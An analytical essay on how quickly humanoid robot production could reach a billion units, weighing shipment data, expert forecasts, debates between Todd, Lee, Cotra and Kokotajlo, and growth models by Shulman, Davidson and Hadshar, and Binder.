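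Counts of humanoid robot shipments vary a lot, but the differences are small compared with a billion. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives figures for the first half of the year from 19,100 worldwide to more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. The larger figure comes from a Chinese industry alliance. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, as Koetsier (2026) reports in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*.

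Who buys the robots matters more, and most buyers still aren't replacing workers. IDC (2026) found that over 85% of the humanoids deployed in 2025 went to performances, education, data collection and guided tours. In the first half of 2026, manufacturing and warehousing together had an 18% share, according to Counterpoint Research. Most of the third quarter's growth came from robots that serve consumers in parks, shops and other public places, so that growth is weak evidence of how industry would respond to robots that could do people's jobs.

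Market forecasters expect far fewer robots than Todd or Epoch AI, because they don't assume a demand shock. IDC forecasts a little over 510,000 humanoids in 2030. Bank of America forecasts 1.2 million, according to Fortune (2026), though the bank also expected 90,000 in 2026, which now looks too high.

Epoch AI also released ten robotics questions with the forecasting platform Metaculus. In early December 2026, forecasters gave an 80% chance that some organisation or state would launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031. They expected Chinese companies to ship 67% of the world's high-precision reducers by the end of 2030, and general-purpose robots to be able to build a small house on their own in August 2032. Only 11 to 31 people had answered each of these questions, so the numbers are rough. On an older Metaculus question, *How many units of humanoid robots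 will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024), forecasters expected a total of 3.47 million humanoids to be sold for housework before 2031.

If a robot that can build a house is a reasonable proxy for Todd's starting point, his five years would run from about 2032 to 2037. Manufacturers might already be making about a million humanoids a year by 2032. To reach a billion by 2037, production would have to quadruple each year, which is slightly slower than US tank production grew during World War II. Todd's five-year estimate is therefore much easier to defend if capable robots arrive after companies have spent years selling less capable ones than if they had arrived in 2025.

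### From a working prototype to mass use

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR, the journalist Timothy B. Lee expects that going from a prototype with all the physical abilities of a person to 100 million or a billion robots in use will take 10 to 20 years. On Todd's path, the stock of robots passes a billion in year five, so Lee's timeline is at least two to four times as long.

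Lee draws on experience with a much simpler machine, Starship's delivery robot, which is a box on wheels that brings people lunch. Six years earlier he had visited a university where these robots already worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He suspects that the work of making them reliable, maintenance costs and thin profit margins slowed their spread. With humanoids he worries most about repairs, since a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week isn't worth buying, however many a factory can make.

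Cotra replied that companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids a year, and that these may be useless mainly because their "brains" are bad. If so, better AI could make existing designs useful without a new prototype. She asked Lee whether it would be right to extrapolate once production was doubling every year and everyone agreed that the bodies were good enough. Lee agreed that manufacturing growth is very predictable once it starts, but said nobody can predict when robots will become durable enough.

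Todd and Lee may disagree less about factories than about when to start counting the years. If production doubled every year from 50,000 humanoids, roughly the output of 2026, it would reach a billion a year after about 14 years, in the middle of Lee's range. Even if it kept doubling about every seven months, as in 2026, it would take between eight and nine years. Lee's 10 to 20 years would also include time spent making robots cheap and durable, which Todd might count as happening before his five years begin.

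People who build robots tend to agree with Lee about how hard it is to go from a few machines to many. The roboticist Rodney Brooks writes that pleasing a few dozen early customers is far easier than operating at scale, and that people wrongly assume supply chains and customer support will take care of themselves. AgiBot, the largest humanoid maker by shipments, had made 20,000 humanoids by September 2026. It describes building a prototype, designing a product for mass production, and setting up supply chains, quality control and maintenance as "entirely separate challenges" (Global Times, *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026).

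Lee also thought that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after people had redesigned machines to have bigger knobs, so he said a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. The number is now rising rapidly, but most of the robots are putting on shows, giving tours or collecting data, and those uses don't test whether they can work for years without constant repairs.

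## How much would AI and robot labour speed up production?

Both of Todd's timelines, five years with converted car factories and 17 years without them, assume that people run the whole build-out. Todd then guesses that a scale-up assisted by superintelligence could be 2 to 10 times faster than anything in history. Dividing his timelines by those factors gives:

| Scenario | People only | 2 times faster | 10 times faster |
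|---|---|---|---|
| Annual production doubles every year from 10,000 | 17 years | 8.5 years | 1.7 years |
| Car factories convert to robots | 5 years | 2.5 years | 0.5 years |

The half-year figure is hard to believe. Annual production would have to double every 11 days, but retooling a single US assembly plant takes 6 to 10 months. Todd doesn't divide the five years by his speed-up factor himself. The factor is relative to historical growth rates, and five years is already faster than any precedent. If robot production grew as fast as wartime synthetic rubber production, reaching a billion robots a year would take 7.5 years, and the same factor would cut that to between nine months and just under four years.

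Todd gives two reasons for the speed-up but doesn't model either. Advanced AI could help manage factory construction, and the first robots could build further factories around the clock. Working around the clock only quadruples the hours in a normal working week, so a tenfold speed-up would also require AI management to more than double the pace.

*The industrial explosion* gives a rough estimate of how much AI management could raise physical output before there are many robots. Davidson and Hadshar think AI could make manual workers about twice as productive by coaching them, and firms about three times as productive by running them better. Office workers who lost their jobs might also double the manual workforce. They put the combined gain at about tenfold. Doubling the manual workforce seems unlikely worldwide, because manual workers already far outnumber office workers. Coaching may also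 help less where workers have to wait for slow machines.

### A billion robots a year within a year?

Kokotajlo went further than Todd in the LessWrong discussion of the essay, *Once robots can do physical jobs*. He guessed that if superintelligent AI directed every part of the process and governments waived red tape, annual production would reach a billion humanoids within about a year, and they would be much better than today's.

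He argued that such an AI would need far less practical experience than a company does. It might study two decades of data from firms like Tesla, Ford and Boston Dynamics, and within a week produce a plan to refit existing factories to make a million robots a year. Carrying out the plan might take six months and would increase production a hundredfold. At the same pace, production would reach a billion robots a year after 15 months.

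Kokotajlo also pointed out that SpaceX seems to move about five times faster than its rival Blue Origin, even though Elon Musk is only one person and his employees can't copy themselves. He thought superintelligence would be at least as far ahead of Musk as Musk is of typical competitors. He found it easier to imagine the scale-up taking less than a year than more, partly because he took nanotechnology seriously, though he allowed that biases might push the other way.

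Todd replied that "another 5x speed-up sounds plausible", which would turn his five years into one.

The SpaceX comparison is weak evidence for this. It covers one pair of companies, chosen because they differ so much, and better thinking probably helps more with designing rockets than with a shortage of gear-cutting machines. A billion robots a year would need about 2,000 times as many planetary reducers as the world now makes. To reach that in a year, reducer makers would have to double their output every month or so, and each doubling would have to include the time needed to build more of the machines that make reducers. Superintelligence might design a robot that needs fewer reducers, but Kokotajlo doesn't explain how it would get around this kind of shortage.

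### When robot labour starts to matter

A commenter called plex objected that Todd had left out robots building robot factories, which looked like the main source of growth, and so his numbers would soon be far too low. Todd doubted that robot workers would make a huge difference at first, because there are already plenty of human workers, though running everything day and night might help. He said companies might later struggle to hire enough people, and robots would let them keep expanding.

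Todd is probably right about the early years. The world could find the 4 to 12 million line workers needed to make a billion robots a year, and on his five-year path only about 11 million robots would be in use at the end of year three. A year later there would be 111 million, able to work as many hours as 440 million full-time employees. plex's point would therefore start to matter just as production approached a billion a year. Growing from a billion to 10 billion a year would depend much more on robot labour.

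Another commenter thought robots should start by building smaller robots, because most manufacturing processes speed up as machines shrink. The commenter had estimated that small self-reproducing robots could double in number in five weeks, but still expected that making a billion robots would take around five years.

### How soon a robot could pay for its replacement

Shulman's argument that the robot population could double in less than a year begins with wages. In his interview with Patel, he supposes that a factory worker earns $50,000 a year. A robot that works around the clock and performs as well as the best workers might produce a few hundred thousand dollars of value a year. If it costs $50,000, it pays for itself within months.

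Shulman doesn't treat this payback time as the doubling time, because a robot's price includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it. Companies might use a factory for ten years and charge a tenth of its cost to each year's output. If the industrial system has to double in one year, that year's output has to cover the factory's full cost, so capital costs rise about tenfold.

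Todd expects savings elsewhere to offset the tenfold rise in capital costs. Mass production, better designs and replacing paid human thinking with AI might cut costs tenfold or more, so a $50,000 robot might cost $5,000 under normal accounting. The rise in capital costs would then bring it back to about $50,000, and the doubling time would still be under a year. He expects the doubling time to fall to months later.

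A simple formula, which Shulman doesn't give, shows how much depends on those savings. Suppose a robot costs *c* under normal accounting and earns *v* a year. If everything has to double in *T* years, each robot bears 10/*T* times the usual capital cost. Treating its whole cost as capital, which is probably too harsh, it breaks even when *vT* = 10*c*/*T*, so

*T* = √(10*c* ÷ *v*)

Davidson and Hadshar use similar reasoning. They start with a US manual worker on $40,000 a year, multiply by three for working day and night and by two for above-average skill, and get $240,000 a year. A $100,000 robot would then pay for itself in five months. But doubling that fast would mean building factories in weeks, so they lengthen their estimate of the doubling time to between one and two years. Binder assumes a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labour costing $30 an hour.

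| Assumptions | Robot cost | Earnings a year | Payback time | Doubling time from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman, before savings | $50,000 | $210,000 | 3 months | 1.5 years |
| Shulman, after tenfold savings | $5,000 | $210,000 | 9 days | 6 months |
| Davidson and Hadshar | $100,000 | $240,000 | 5 months | 2 years |
| Binder | $30,000 | $263,000 | 6 weeks | 1.1 years |

Shulman gave no exact figure for earnings, so the table uses an assumed $50,000 a year for a 40-hour week, scaled up to 168 hours. Without the savings he assumes, the doubling time is about a year and a half. That is still within one to two years, but his claim of less than a year depends on the savings.

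Davidson and Hadshar then halve their estimated doubling time to about a year or less, because AI would remove the cost of human thinking from robot construction. Under the formula, halving the cost shortens a two-year doubling time only to 1.4 years, because faster doubling raises each robot's share of the factory's cost.

All of these calculations value robots at today's wages, which are high because workers are scarce. As robots multiplied, each extra one would earn less unless machines, buildings and power stations multiplied too.

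### How fast industry could copy itself

Davidson and Hadshar put more weight on a method that doesn't use wages. They divide the value of a factory's physical capital by the value it adds in a year. A $1 billion factory that adds $1 billion a year could, in principle, make its own equivalent in a year. US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of capital, which gives about two years. (They print both figures in billions, evidently by mistake.)

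They adjust this in both directions. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and human labour is roughly half the cost of producing physical capital, but automated factories could run at night. AI management might then shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

Their main text puts the initial doubling time of the robot stock "on the order of a year", but the appendix ends with "on the order of a few years". The longer estimate fits their precedents better, since solar panels, smartphones and electric cars doubled about every two years. They also cite Todd's essay for the point that even with perfect humanoid designs, making millions of robots would take years. For the distant future, they suggest doubling times of days or weeks, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks.

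The manufacturing figures leave out the mines, power stations and railways that factories depend on. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) includes them by using US input-output tables, the official accounts of what each industry buys from every other. He divides the economy into 398 sectors and assumes that robots and AI do all the work, with no other new technology. If *x* lists each sector's yearly output and the economy grows at rate *g*, then

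*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx* + *c*

Here *Ax* is what industries use up, such as the steel in a machine. *Dx* replaces worn-out equipment, *gBx* is the new equipment that growth requires, and *c* is what people consume. Binder sets consumption to zero and finds the mix of industries that allows the highest *g*. The doubling time is (ln 2)/*g*. The table gives his results as doubling times in years, and each row adds a complication to the one above.

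| | Equipment used as today | Plants staffed around the clock | No downtime at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Paying for robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

In the fastest-growing mix, machinery rises from 1% of output to 17% and construction from 5% to nearly 20%, while robot manufacturing makes up only 1.4%. Once robots can do the work, the main limit on growth is the supply of everything else.

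Robot costs still matter somewhat more than Binder suggests. He writes in his August essay that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips wouldn't slow growth significantly. But in his earlier results, that increase lengthens the doubling time from about 11 months to 18 with round-the-clock staffing.

### Starting from today's economy

The US economy is far from that mix, because it makes too many consumer goods and services and too few machines. Binder therefore models the transition with 71 sectors, holding consumption at its present level. He tracks energy output, since everything needs energy and its supply is slow to expand.

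Energy output takes 4.3 years to double if plants keep their present hours and 2.4 years if they run around the clock. The next doubling takes about 1.9 years at present hours and 1.4 years around the clock. These figures assume that new factories start producing immediately. Realistic construction delays would increase the 2.4 years to about four.

Assuming round-the-clock operation and leaving out those delays, the model projects about 20 million robots in use around year four and hundreds of millions by year eight. On Todd's five-year path, the stock would be about 111 million at the end of year four and 1.1 billion a year later.

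If the robot stock in Binder's model doubles about once a year, roughly half the robots in use were made in the past year. That implies production of about 10 million a year around year four, compared with Todd's 100 million, and perhaps 100 to 250 million a year by year eight. Production would reach a billion a year around year ten or eleven. But Binder models only the US, and his planner builds only the robots that the growing industries need. If buyers wanted more robots for homes and shops, manufacturers could make them faster.

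Binder also finds that tearing down or repurposing existing buildings and machines would save a few months at most, because most existing capital either makes things people still need or is housing, which is little use for building factories. Todd's plan to convert car factories is compatible with this finding, because Binder is measuring how fast the whole economy grows, and robot making is a tiny part of it. Converting car plants could greatly increase the number of robots in the first few years without making energy output double much sooner.

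### Possible or likely?

Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is an interview with Binder. Someone who shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". Binder partly accepts this. He writes that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right.

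His model assumes a fully automated economy from the first day, but automation would spread gradually and some tasks would be hard to automate. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 could do the remaining one. This works only if those people can learn the remaining jobs, which AI coaching would make easier, and can get to where the jobs are.

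Todd doesn't think robots need human-like hands. People who have lost an arm can farm and weld with a split hook, a prosthesis with two rigid, cable-operated fingers and no sense of touch. Engineers can also mount a tool directly on a robot arm, or redesign the task.

A bigger gap in the model is that it doesn't capture shortages of particular parts. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader thought advanced chips might be the main bottleneck. Binder answered that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, and that producers could make up for long lead times by expanding further. But he admitted he hadn't looked into it in detail and that a larger sector could hide a bottleneck. Reducers could be one such bottleneck. A model that groups them with other machinery can shift spending towards them, but it can't show how long their makers would take to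 expand.

Another reader asked who would buy all this output if people stayed in control. Binder's August essay has a good answer for the early years, which is that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or over three doublings. Commenters suggested that arms races and ideological projects could create demand beyond that, which is possible but much less certain.

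People might also consume more and invest less. Binder calculates that an economy that reinvests half its output would still double every 20 months. He expects competition to keep investment high, since after two years a country that saved everything would produce about twice as much as a rival that started at the same size but saved half.

Todd makes a similar argument about regulation. If one state or country bans the robots, another will take the profits, and even if the US and China agreed on a ban, every other country would have to follow it too. He concedes that regulation will slow deployment, but thinks stopping deployment entirely would be very hard.

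Businesses may also take time to adopt AI workers once they exist. Binder says a delay of a few years hardly matters when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable for his question, but a few years would be enough to double Todd's five-year figure. Binder also expects AI workers to spread quickly, because they would join the economy more like skilled employees than like a new kind of vehicle. Lee gave a counterexample in his debate with Cotra. He said Waymo's self-driving technology basically works now, but the company will still need years to make most taxis driverless.

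### What this means for forecasts of an industrial explosion

Todd now treats robot production as part of a larger feedback loop. In his 2026 article for 80,000 Hours, he argues that without robots, an explosion in AI abilities would peter out once extra thinking stopped being useful. With robots, the income from their work could pay for building more of them. He cites a result from Epoch AI that, in a standard economic model, general-purpose robots costing under $10,000 would make output grow by 30% a year. Output would then double about every 2.6 years, which is slower than most of Binder's figures.

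Todd describes two camps. One expects AI to improve itself over 3 to 12 months and industry to accelerate afterwards, as in the *AI 2027* scenario. The other expects everything to speed up gradually over 5 to 20 years. His guess of a 2- to 10-fold speed-up matters most if the first camp is right, because superintelligence would then arrive while there were still few robots, and the time needed to build more would limit what it could do in the physical world.

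His own view is in between. He thinks AI will more likely than not speed up its own research, but probably in the 2030s, when more robots are already in place. If manufacturers were making 10 million a year by then, production would reach a billion a year in less than seven years if it doubled annually. With Todd's speed-up, it would take between eight months and a little over three years.
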